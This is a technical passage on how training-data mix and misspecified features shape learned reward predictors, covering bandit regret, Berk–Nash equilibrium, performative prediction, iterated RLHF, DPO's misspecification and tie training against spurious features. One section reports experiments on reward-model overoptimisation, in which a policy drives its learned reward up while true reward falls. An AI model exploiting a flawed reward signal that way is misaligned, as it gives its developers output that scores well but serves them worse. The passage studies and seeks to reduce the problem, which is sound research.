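Two actions and one feature are enough to produce every kind of long-run behaviour. The earlier predictor's only feature is 3 for the first action and 1 for the second, so it predicts a higher reward for the first action when its weight is positive and for the second when its weight is negative. For any mix of the two actions in the training data, the weight lies between a third of the first action's reward and the second action's reward. The table assumes that 10% of choices are random and that the predictor is refitted on the latest batch.

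| Rewards | Possible weights | Long-run favourite |
|---|---|---|
| 20, 3 | 3 to 6.7 | First, the better action |
| 3, 20 | 1 to 20 | First, the worse action |
| 3, −3 | −3 to 1 | Whichever action dominated the first batch |
| −3, 3 | −1 to 3 | Alternates |

In the second row, a negative weight would make the predictor choose the better action, but no mix of data produces a negative weight. In the third row, a learner that starts with mostly second actions gets a weight of −1.7. It then predicts −5.1 for the first action and −1.7 for the second, so it keeps choosing the second, which earns −3, and rarely tries the first, which earns 3.

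With more exploration, the learner ranks the better action first in the last two rows, provided it chooses at random more than half the time. More exploration doesn't help in the second row, where even perfectly balanced data give a positive weight. It can also add self-consistent points. *Understanding the theoretical properties of projected Bellman equation* (2025) gives an example from Q-learning, a method for learning values, in which the equation has one solution when the exploration rate is below about 0.1 and two when it is above, only one of which leads to the best policy.

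Young and Sutton (2020), in *Understanding the Pathologies of Approximate Policy Evaluation when Combined with Greedification*, construct the same failures for value predictions. Their agent goes left or right at the start, and each later situation on one path shares a feature with a situation on the other. In the worst example, the right path earns 2 in total and the left path earns 0. When the agent goes left, it learns the correct value of 0 for the first situation on the left, but it also assigns −1 to the first on the right, which shares a feature with a later situation on the left. When the agent goes right, it learns the correct value of 2 for the first situation on the right, but it assigns 3 to the first on the left for the same reason. Going left looks better in both cases, so the agent always ends up on the worse path.

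Under either policy, the predictor fits the situations the agent visits with zero error. The same is true in the table if the learner takes only one action. All of the predictor's errors are on the action not taken, and its predictions for that action determine whether the agent switches.

### When the better action always wins

The first row of the table comes from Banerjee and Gopalan's *Bad Values but Good Behavior*. The paper defines an action's *robust observation region* as the set of true rewards for which that action is best and every sampling mix gives a predictor that ranks it first. Every projection is an average of exact fits, so it is enough to check that each exact fit ranks the action first.

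The size of the prediction errors doesn't affect which action the learner chooses. With rewards of 20 and 3, some weight predicts both to within 2.75, much less than their difference of 17. With rewards of 20 and 18, every weight misses at least one of them by 8.5 or more, although they differ by only 2. The fitted weight is still positive under every mix, so the learner still chooses the first action.

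The usual measure of performance in such problems is *regret*, the total reward lost compared with always choosing the best action. Banerjee and Gopalan prove that if the rewards lie strictly inside the robust region, an ε-greedy learner that explores with probability 1/√n in round n has regret of order √N after N rounds. LinUCB, which adds a bonus for uncertainty, has regret of order d√N with d features. Both results allow noisy rewards and apply to the unmodified algorithms.

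Most of the ε-greedy learner's regret comes from exploring. In 10,000 rounds it makes about 200 random choices, and about 100 of them pick the worse action. Each of those earns a reward of 3 instead of 20, which adds 17 to the regret, for a total of about 1,700. Always choosing the worse action would give a regret of 170,000.

Similar guarantees hold when the best action depends on context, provided the predictor ranks the best action first in every context. The three-response example fails this condition because its exact fits have slopes of 1, −1 and 0, and none of them ranks medium responses strictly first. A developer usually can't check the condition in advance, because it depends on the true rewards.

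This guarantee can hold alongside worst-case results that seem to conflict with it. In *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL*, Lattimore and colleagues give an algorithm whose regret includes a term of about ε√d per round, up to a logarithmic factor, where ε is now the largest error of the best linear fit. They also show that, when there are about as many actions as rounds, no algorithm can do substantially better on every problem, so worst-case regret grows in proportion to N. Their bound covers the hardest rewards within ε of the feature span, whereas rewards belong to the robust region based on how the features rank them.

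Another condition compares each action's prediction error with its *gap*, the amount by which its reward falls short of the best. *Corruption-Robust Linear Bandits* (2024) shows that regret can grow more slowly than N if some linear predictor's error on every action is at most 1/(64√d) of that action's gap. It also shows that this limit can't be loosened much, because regret can grow in proportion to N once the ratio of error to gap exceeds roughly 1/√d, ignoring logarithmic factors. The example with rewards of 20 and 18 fails this condition by a wide margin. A predictor that is exact for the first action, as the condition requires, is wrong about the second by 11.3, more than five times the gap, yet the learner never prefers the second action.

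If neither condition holds, the learner can stop using the features. *No-Regret Linear Bandits under Gap-Adjusted Misspecification* (2025) describes an earlier method, from *Misspecified Linear Bandits*, that tests whether rewards are linear and, if they aren't, switches to a separate estimate for each action. Averaging each response's rewards separately would solve the three-response example, but this approach works only when there are few enough actions to try each one repeatedly.

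### Berk–Nash equilibrium

*Berk-Nash Equilibrium* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2014) gives a general theory of people who learn from the consequences of their own choices while using a wrong model. In equilibrium, each person's strategy is optimal given their beliefs, and those beliefs put all their weight on the versions of the model that best fit the data the strategy generates. The best fit minimizes the KL divergence between the true and predicted outcome distributions, weighted by how often the person takes each action. If the model assumes normal errors with a fixed variance, this divergence is a constant plus a fixed multiple of the mean squared error, so the best fit is the least-squares fit.

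One of their examples is a monopolist who can charge a price of 2 or 10. Average sales are 34 at the low price and 2 at the high one. The monopolist believes that sales equal a − b × price, with a between 33 and 40 and b between 3 and 3.5. The true values, a = 42 and b = 4, are outside those ranges. Whichever price the monopolist always charges, the best-fitting beliefs make the other price look more profitable.

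In the only equilibrium, the monopolist mixes the two prices, charging the low one in 35 of every 36 periods. It then believes that a = 40 and b = 10/3, so it expects either price to earn 66.7. The low price actually earns 68 and the high price 20. Yaw Nyarko studied a special case in 1991 and found that no single price was a steady state.

Esponda and Pouzo prove that allowing mixtures guarantees that an equilibrium exists when the sets of actions and outcomes are finite and the model meets mild conditions. They also prove that if behaviour settles down, it settles on an equilibrium, though they don't guarantee that it settles. This second result assumes that small random shocks affect how attractive each action is, so that behaviour changes smoothly with beliefs. There is also a partial converse. People can learn to play a given equilibrium from some starting beliefs if they make mistakes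 that shrink over time and all the best-fitting models agree about the actions people actually take.

In the three-response example with 10% random choices, any policy that produces short and long responses equally often is an equilibrium. The fitted line is then flat, so all responses have the same predicted reward and any choice among them is optimal under that prediction. The average reward can be anything from 0.03, if the chatbot produces medium responses only when choosing at random, to 0.93, if all its non-random choices are medium. The greedy learner that pools its data approaches the worst of these equilibria. The best one is fragile because any slope in the fitted line makes the chatbot switch to short or long responses.

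### Performative prediction

Computer scientists call this feedback *performative prediction*. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) consider a model whose predictions influence its future data. For example, a bank that predicts an applicant will default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Their framework is broader than the one here because predictions can change the expected outcome for an input as well as the mix of inputs. They call a self-consistent model *performatively stable*, meaning that it has the smallest average loss on the data it causes.

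Stable points need not exist. In one example, the outcome is 1 whenever the prediction is below one half and 0 otherwise. Repeated refitting then gives predictions of 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on.

Their main theorem gives conditions under which repeated refitting converges to a unique stable point, with the error shrinking by at least a constant factor each round:

- *Sensitivity.* If the weights move by a distance D, the data distribution moves by at most εD. The distance between distributions is the earth mover's distance, the least average distance that examples must move to turn one distribution into the other.
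- *Smoothness.* The gradient of the loss changes by at most β times any change in the weights or in the example.
- *Strong convexity.* The loss curves upwards by at least γ in every direction.
- *Weak feedback.* ε is less than γ/β.

Refitting can fail to converge if any of these conditions fails. A stable point exists under weaker conditions, namely a closed and bounded set of weights, a continuous convex loss and any finite sensitivity. Perdomo and colleagues also prove that repeated gradient steps converge under a stricter limit on the sensitivity. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) still gives these conditions as the basic guarantee.

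The greedy chatbot has no finite sensitivity, because an arbitrarily small change in slope can switch 90% of its responses from long to short. A smoother policy can satisfy that condition. Suppose the chatbot chooses each response with probability proportional to exp(t × prediction), which is the exponential tilt with a uniform starting policy. If the current slope is s, refitting on the latest batch gives a slope of

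−sinh(ts) / (2 + cosh(ts)).

For a small slope s, the next slope is about −ts/3. At t = 2, the slope goes from 0.37 to −0.25, then 0.16, then −0.11, and converges to 0, as it does from any starting value if t is below 3. At a slope of 0, the chatbot gives each response a third of the time, and its average reward is 1/3. At t = 5, the slope ends up alternating between about 0.97 and −0.97, and the average reward is below 0.01.

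The theorem doesn't directly cover this example, even when t is small. It requires the loss on each individual response to be strongly convex in the weights. With two or more features, the weights can always move in some direction without changing a given response's prediction, so the squared error on that response is flat in that direction. Weight decay adds the missing curvature, and Perdomo and colleagues suggest this kind of penalty for losses that are convex but not strongly convex.

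Keeping old data also helps refitting converge. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami, 2024) proves that refitting on data from earlier rounds as well as the latest one converges for a broader class of problems, and finds faster convergence on several benchmarks. In the three-response example with the smooth policy, pooling all the data brings the slope to 0 for every t, including values at which the slope alternates forever if each refit uses only the latest batch.

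Stability alone is weak evidence that a model is good. Perdomo and colleagues show that if the loss is strongly convex and the sensitivity is small, a stable model lies close to the model with the lowest loss on the data it induces. But *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives examples in which the only stable model has the highest such loss of any model.

Even the lowest loss would not be the right goal for a system that chooses actions. Suppose the chatbot doesn't explore, and its predictor assigns rewards of −2, −1 and 0 to short, medium and long responses. The chatbot always gives long responses, which earn 0 as predicted, so it never collects data that would correct the other two predictions. The predictor is stable and has the lowest possible loss on its own data, even though the chatbot earns no reward.

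### Retraining reward models in rounds

Language-model developers often repeat the cycle of collecting comparisons, training a reward model and optimising a policy against it. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), tested whether this repetition stops true reward from falling as optimisation continues. They trained a 410-million-parameter policy against reward models with 70 million or 160 million parameters, and used a 7-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judges. In each of four rounds, they added comparisons of the latest policy's answers to 1,000 instructions.

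Retraining helped considerably. The first round's policy had negative true scores once its KL divergence from the starting policy passed about 200. By the fourth round, policies that restarted from the original model each round still had positive scores at that divergence, whether the reward model was trained on only the latest comparisons, all comparisons, or a fixed-size sample from every round. Training on all comparisons worked best, and with it the balance between score and KL divergence improved each round rather than alternating as the results did in the three-response example. The gains shrank after about three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained.

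Keeping all the data may have helped mostly because there was more of it. By the fourth round, the full set was four times as large as the latest batch. The fixed-size sample also mixed old and new comparisons, but did only slightly better than the latest batch alone. In the three-response example, by contrast, each batch could be unlimited and only the mix mattered.

Wolf and colleagues got the most reliable results by returning to the original policy at the start of every round. When they continued from the previous round's policy instead, it over-optimised again in the second round, and its average true score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. Its outputs had become less varied, which limited how much later training could improve it. Starting each round partway between the previous round's starting and final policies gave steady improvement on average, but the runs that had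 over-optimised most did not recover.

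## How far the result carries over to neural reward models trained on comparisons

Unlike the predictor in the earlier sections, the reward models in those retraining experiments learn from comparisons between answers instead of numerical rewards, and training changes their features as well as the weights on them. The easiest case to start with is learning from comparisons with the features frozen.

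### Fitting comparisons

Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that a rater prefers answer a to answer b with probability

σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)).

Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 4 gives 98%. Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change these probabilities, so comparisons can't determine the overall level of reward, and a constant feature has no effect.

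Training looks for the model f that makes the raters' choices most probable. Suppose raters prefer a to b with probability p, and the model predicts q. The average loss on this pair is

−p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q) = KL(p‖q) + H(p).

KL(p‖q) is the KL divergence between the true and predicted choices. H(p) measures how unpredictable the raters are and doesn't depend on the model. With unlimited data, training therefore minimises

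Σ n_ab KL(p_ab ‖ σ(f(a) − f(b))),

where n_ab is the share of comparisons that pair a with b. The pair frequencies take the place of the training distribution P, and H(p) takes the place of the noise variance.

If f is a weighted sum of frozen features, much of the linear result carries over exactly. At the best weights, the slope of the loss is zero, which means that

Σ n_ab (p_ab − q_ab)(φ(a) − φ(b)) = 0.

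The errors in the predicted probabilities are therefore orthogonal to the differences in features. This is enough for a version of Pythagoras's theorem. For any other function g in the feature span, with predicted probabilities q′,

Σ n KL(p‖q′) = Σ n KL(p‖q) + Σ n KL(q‖q′).

The cross term is the sum of n(p − q) times the difference between the two models' predicted reward gaps, which is zero by orthogonality. So if a finite best fit exists, all best fits make the same predictions on the compared pairs. If the problem is realisable, the choice of pairs also doesn't matter, provided the comparisons determine the weights.

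### Near-ties count most

When the prediction is close to the truth, the KL divergence is approximately a weighted squared error on the difference in reward:

KL(p‖q) ≈ ½ p(1 − p) [(r(a) − r(b)) − (f(a) − f(b))]².

The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 for a tie, 0.20 for a reward difference of 1 and 0.018 for a difference of 4. An error on a pair whose rewards differ by 4 therefore counts about 7% as much as the same error on a tie. Raters almost always agree about such a pair, so their choices contain little information about the exact size of the difference.

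In the three-response example, suppose the developer draws both responses in each pair independently from P. Ordinary least squares on the reward differences again gives a slope of 0.37, because the average squared difference between two independent errors is twice their variance. The Bradley–Terry fit gives a slightly flatter slope of 0.35, because short and long responses tie and comparisons between them therefore get extra weight. Long responses still get the highest prediction.

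The difference is larger when rewards are larger. If medium responses have a reward of 4 instead of 1, the least-squares slope also quadruples, to 1.47, but the Bradley–Terry slope rises only to 0.79, so the Bradley–Terry weights are no longer proportional to the rewards. For any rewards of this shape, the slope is still positive if raters compare short with medium responses more often than medium with long ones, and negative if they do the opposite.

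Raters usually compare two answers to the same question, so anything that depends only on the question cancels. In the earlier example with an easy and a hard question, comparisons within each question give length the correct weight of +0.1, whereas ratings gave it −0.26.

Comparisons also create a new kind of misspecification, which can remain even when every response has its own indicator feature. With ratings, those features always make the problem realisable. Suppose raters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each with probability 0.73. No assignment of rewards produces this cycle. If all three pairs are equally common, the fitted rewards are equal. If A against B is the most common comparison and the other two are equally rare, the fitted order from highest reward to lowest is A, C, B. If B against C is the most common instead, the order is B, A, C. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*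 (2026) proves that a closely related method, direct preference optimisation, still has a unique solution for any table of preferences when every response appears in the comparisons. The solution depends on the mix of comparisons.

### When the policy is also the reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, is one of the direct alignment methods mentioned earlier, which need no separate reward model. If the policy can take any form, the best policy π under a KL penalty of strength β is the exponential tilt of the starting policy π₀, with probabilities proportional to π₀ exp(r/β). Solving for the reward gives

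r = β log(π/π₀) + a term that depends only on the question.

That last term cancels in comparisons, so DPO uses β log(π/π₀) as an *implicit reward* and adjusts the policy until this reward fits the comparisons. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) proves that the resulting policy is the KL-penalised optimum for its own implicit reward, so the earlier analysis of optimising against an inaccurate predictor also applies to DPO.

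A language model has far fewer parameters than there are possible responses, so its implicit reward can't match every reward function. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) proves that DPO projects the true reward onto the set of implicit rewards that the policy can express. The projection minimises the same KL sum as above, weighted by how many times each pair was compared.

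Their example has three responses with true rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The policy has one parameter, θ, and chooses them with probabilities proportional to exp(θ), exp(−θ) and 1. It starts at θ = 0, where all three are equally likely. The implicit reward behaves like a linear predictor with a single feature, equal to 1, −1 and 0 for the three responses. If nearly all comparisons are between the first and third responses, DPO raises θ to fit them, because the first is better than the third. This also lowers the probability of the second response, which is the best of the three.

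The table gives the results for β = 1. In the second row, raters compare the first and third responses ten times as often as either of the other two pairs. The last row shows the best policy in this family under the KL-penalised objective with the true rewards.

| Policy | First | Second | Third | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 2.00 |
| DPO, mostly first against third | 0.47 | 0.21 | 0.32 | 1.90 |
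| DPO, equal numbers of each pair | 0.21 | 0.48 | 0.31 | 2.17 |
| AuxDPO, any mix | 0.19 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 2.20 |
| KL-penalised optimum | 0.09 | 0.66 | 0.25 | 2.42 |

In the second row, DPO lowers the average reward even with unlimited data, exact optimisation and a starting policy that produces each response often. Changing the training mix reverses the learned preference, as in the three-response example with lengths.

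Gopalan and colleagues propose a remedy called AuxDPO, which adds a separate adjustable offset to the implicit reward of each response during training. The offsets must be orthogonal, under the starting policy, to the gradients of the policy's log-probabilities. For small changes to the policy, those gradients act as its features, so the offsets can absorb the residual of an ordinary least-squares projection weighted by the starting policy. The policy then learns the projection regardless of the comparison counts. In the example, the least-squares weight on the feature 1, −1, 0 is (2 − 3)/2 = −0.5, which is AuxDPO's θ. This agrees with the KL-penalised optimum only when β is large and the policy moves little. At β = 1, the optimum is near −1.

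Gopalan and colleagues tested the method on MMLU-Pro, a set of about 12,000 questions with ten possible answers each. They trained Llama 3.1 8B either on UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset, or on 80% of the MMLU-Pro questions, and measured the percentage of answers it got right:

| Method | Trained on UltraFeedback | Trained on MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 25.4 | 25.4 |
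| DPO | 27.1 | 46.6 |
| IPO | 31.7 | 47.2 |
| DPOP | 32.6 | 48.3 |
| AuxDPO | 39.3 | 52.0 |

IPO and DPOP are variants of DPO. A second test measured how often a model gave the better of two answers the higher probability, using three models, two benchmarks and both kinds of training data. AuxDPO improved most in 11 of the 12 combinations, and IPO improved most in the other. The gains over DPO were often largest when the training data came from a different source than the test.

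These results are stronger evidence that AuxDPO works in practice than that the theory correctly explains why. The experiments didn't include training with a separate reward model, whose result AuxDPO tries to reproduce. Language models also usually have far more parameters than there are responses in the data. If the gradients for those responses are linearly independent, only zero offsets satisfy the orthogonality condition exactly on the data. The practical version replaces this condition with a penalty, so the offsets may help for reasons the theory doesn't cover.

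A separate reward model may not solve the problem either. The comparison with DPO assumes this model learns the true rewards, but a misspecified one has its own projection error. The policy's limits also matter. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers rewards that only mark answers right or wrong, where the ideal policy is the starting model with its wrong answers removed. For some standard language models and simple checkers, no model that generates text one token at a time can match that ideal.

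### Other proposals for repairing DPO

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, attribute the problem to the starting policy. They argue that DPO is equivalent to training with a separate reward model only if the KL-penalised optimum ranks every preferred response above the rejected one. If the starting policy gives the worse of two answers nine times as often as the better one, their rewards differ by 1, and β = 1, the optimum still gives the worse answer about 3.3 times as often.

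But with unlimited Bradley–Terry comparisons and a fully flexible policy, DPO reaches the same optimum, because the implicit reward formula holds whichever response the optimal policy makes more likely. The condition therefore identifies when both methods give a bad result, and the claim that they are equivalent only under this condition is too strong. The proposed alternative adds constraints that make preferred responses more likely than rejected ones, which changes the goal for both methods.

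*Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (Viano, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) adds numerical ratings that estimate how much better the preferred answer is, for example from a stronger language model. One of its methods, ML-RDPO, adds a squared error on this difference to the DPO loss. Under misspecification, giving the ratings more weight would move the limit from the Bradley–Terry projection towards the least-squares one.

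Ratings also make large differences in reward easier to learn. The factor p(1 − p) shrinks roughly like exp(−d) when the reward difference d is large, and existing error bounds for DPO grow exponentially with the range of rewards. Viano and colleagues prove that sufficiently accurate ratings prevent this growth. In tests on three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, their methods RDPO and ML-RDPO had the highest and second-highest average win rates against the starting models. But their proofs assume that the policy can represent the optimum for any bounded reward, so they don't cover the failure in the three-response DPO example.

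### When training changes the features

If developers train only the last layer of a network, the linear result is exact for squared error, and the KL version is exact for comparisons. It also holds approximately when all the parameters θ change a little from their starting values θ₀, because

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀)·(θ − θ₀).

The gradient ∇f(x; θ₀) acts as a feature list with one entry per parameter. With squared error, training projects the residuals of the starting predictions onto the span of these features and adds the result to those predictions. As the parameters move further from θ₀, the gradients change, and so does the span.

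A network with one hidden unit shows the consequences. Suppose the prediction for a response is

c + a max(0, v × length + k),

and training adjusts a, c, v and k. The hidden unit is zero on one side of a threshold and rises in a straight line on the other, and training can move the threshold. For short, medium and long responses with rewards of 0, 1 and 0, the best fits are:

| Short, medium, long | Best predictions | Mean squared error |
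|---|---|---|
| 0.45, 0.45, 0.10 | 0, 0.82, 0.82 | 0.08 |
| ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | 0, 0.5, 0.5 or 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.17 |
| 0.10, 0.45, 0.45 | 0.82, 0.82, 0 | 0.08 |

With the first mix, the hidden unit separates short responses from the rest, and with the last, it separates long ones. So the mix affects which feature the network learns as well as the weight on it. With equal shares there are two best fits, and the starting parameters can determine which one training finds. If a linear predictor trained by least squares has more than one best fit, they all give the same predictions on the training inputs.

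At any point where training with squared error converges, the residual is still orthogonal to the derivative of the prediction with respect to each parameter. For a weight in the last layer, that derivative is the hidden feature it multiplies, so the final predictions are the projection of the expected reward onto the features the network learned. In the first row, these features are equivalent to a constant and an indicator for "not short", which gave the same predictions earlier. The density-ratio bound also still holds, since it applies to any predictor. The bound on how far a change in the mix can move the weights no longer applies, because it requires a fixed feature list.

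### When a network can fit all its data

A large network can often fit every training example. If it can, and each input is labeled with its exact expected reward, the best fits are all the functions with zero error on those inputs, however often each input appears. The proportions of the inputs can still affect which of these functions training reaches. The functions can disagree on inputs that never occur in training, as with the linear predictor trained only on medium responses.

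Raters often judge each pair only once, so the data contain a single choice even if raters would prefer a to b only 73% of the time. A flexible network can agree with every recorded choice and keep reducing its loss by increasing the predicted differences in reward, so there is no finite best fit. Yang and colleagues cite a 2024 finding by Fisch and others that DPO's implicit rewards can grow towards infinity, often producing policies that give even preferred responses almost no probability.

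This growth also weakens importance weighting. If a comparison has weight u and the model already predicts a large difference m in the right direction, its pull on the parameters is roughly proportional to

u exp(−m) = exp(−(m − log u)).

A weight of 4.5, which the earlier reweighting gave to long responses, has the same effect as reducing m by 1.5. This reduction matters when m is 2 but hardly at all when m is 50.

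This calculation fits with Byrd and Lipton (2019), who found that importance weights affect neural networks less as training continues. In their experiments, weight decay and batch normalisation, which rescales a network's activations, restored some of the effect, but dropout, which randomly switches units off, did not. Weight decay stops the predicted differences from growing indefinitely, so the importance weights keep some influence. A reward model trained for only one pass through its data may also finish training before the effect fades.

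Example weights that matter only early in training can still have a lasting effect if they change the features. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (Higuchi, Kawata et al., 2026) studies this in a network with one hidden layer, trained on numerical rewards. Each input is a vector of d independent normal variables, and its expected reward depends only on its position along one unknown direction. The first stage of training turns the hidden units towards that direction, weighting each example by exp(y/β₁), where y is the observed reward. The second stage freezes the hidden units and fits the last layer by weighted ridge regression.

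The weights can speed up the first stage because the exponential includes higher powers of the reward. The square or cube of a reward may correlate with simple functions of the hidden direction even when the reward itself doesn't. Higuchi and colleagues prove that, for any fixed β₁ above a threshold that doesn't grow with d, a constant fraction of the hidden units find the direction with high probability. If β₁ is too small, a few misleading examples with high rewards can dominate training before the network has learned the relevant feature.

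The second stage is again a linear problem, with importance weights chosen to approximate the distribution of an optimised policy. Optimising harder means using a smaller β₂, the second-stage counterpart of β₁. If the reward has a rounded peak like a parabola's, halving β₂ multiplies the approximation part of their bound on lost reward by about 3.4. A separate factor for how well the training data cover the policy's responses can increase it further. The weights can also come from a preliminary reward model instead of observed rewards, which is closer to practice. In that case, the general bound worsens as the hidden units span more dimensions. With ten dimensions, halving β₂ multiplies the same part by up to 64. These are upper bounds, so actual losses may be much smaller.

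### Comparing frozen and trained features

Neither frozen nor trained features do better in every experiment. When Gopalan and colleagues varied the share of each network's blocks that they trained, accuracy generally rose with that share, although the gains became smaller above three quarters.

Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025), in *Context Matters*, found an advantage for learning features separately. Their simulated robot asks people about one feature at a time to learn how the situation changes its importance, such as how distance from a stove matters differently when the stove is hot or cold. It then uses those features to learn rewards from preference comparisons. The baseline was a shared representation trained on comparisons from as many as 50 tasks. Learning features separately took about a tenth as many preference comparisons to reach the same accuracy, and was up to 15% more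 accurate with only 5 to 10 comparisons. However, the simulated users' rewards were weighted sums of this kind of feature, so the problem was close to realisable by design.

### Neural evidence on spurious features

The clearest evidence that neural models still depend on their training mix comes from controlled experiments with spurious features. Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, start with DPO policies whose implicit reward is a weighted sum of fixed features. Let μ be the average difference between the features of the preferred and rejected answers, and let Σ be the average matrix of products of those differences. For small changes to the policy, the change in the weights solves

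Σw = (2/β)μ.

This is the version of the fixed-point equation Aw = b for comparisons. Moya and colleagues conclude that spurious features generally get nonzero weight if they differ on average between preferred and rejected answers or correlate with the features that matter. They also conclude that more data from the same distribution doesn't help.

A correlated but spurious feature gets weight only if it helps to predict choices in a way the other features can't, as length did when quality was measured badly. If the model has all the features that matter and the choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, the problem is realisable, and the exact fit gives spurious features no weight, however strong the correlation.

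The remedy is to add *ties*, pairs of answers that are equally good but differ in their spurious features, and to choose the winner at random. Relying on spurious features to predict these winners increases the training loss. In the simplest case, if a quarter of the comparisons are ties and the spurious features vary five times as much in ties as in ordinary pairs, the spurious weights shrink to at most 37.5% of their original size.

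Moya and colleagues then trained a neural network that received only a scrambled mixture of the relevant and spurious features. On test pairs where the spurious correlation was reversed, its accuracy stayed near 25% as the training set grew. With ties as a quarter of the data, accuracy rose to about 70%. They also trained a language model to choose between hotels, where details such as the age of the building predicted quality in training but didn't affect it:

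| Test data | Without ties | With ties |
|---|---|---|
| Same correlation as in training | 92.3% | 92.4% |
| Correlation suppressed | 74.0% | 82.9% |
| Correlation reversed | 64.2% | 86.7% |

A developer who tested only on data like the training data would see no difference between the two models, much as two linear predictors trained almost entirely on medium responses looked equally accurate.

A tie has no effect if the model already scores both answers equally, so *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) selects the ties with the largest difference in score. In another version of the hotel task, with the correlation reversed, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model reached 92.1% accuracy with 500 selected ties and 74.6% with 500 random ones. In a task where safer answers usually contained more emojis during training and fewer in the test, the figures were 68.4% and 59.3%.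 The hotels' true quality included a random term that price, distance and rating didn't reveal. Any detail that tracked true quality therefore also carried information about that term, so using it could help the model fit its training data.

Making ties requires a way to know that two answers are equally good. In these experiments the researchers controlled the relevant features, but this is rarely possible with real answers. A discussion under the post *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better* considers a developer who has only a quick and a careful judgement of quality, both imperfect. Ties based on the careful judgement would make the model rely less on what merely looks good at a glance, but they couldn't correct mistakes in the careful judgement.
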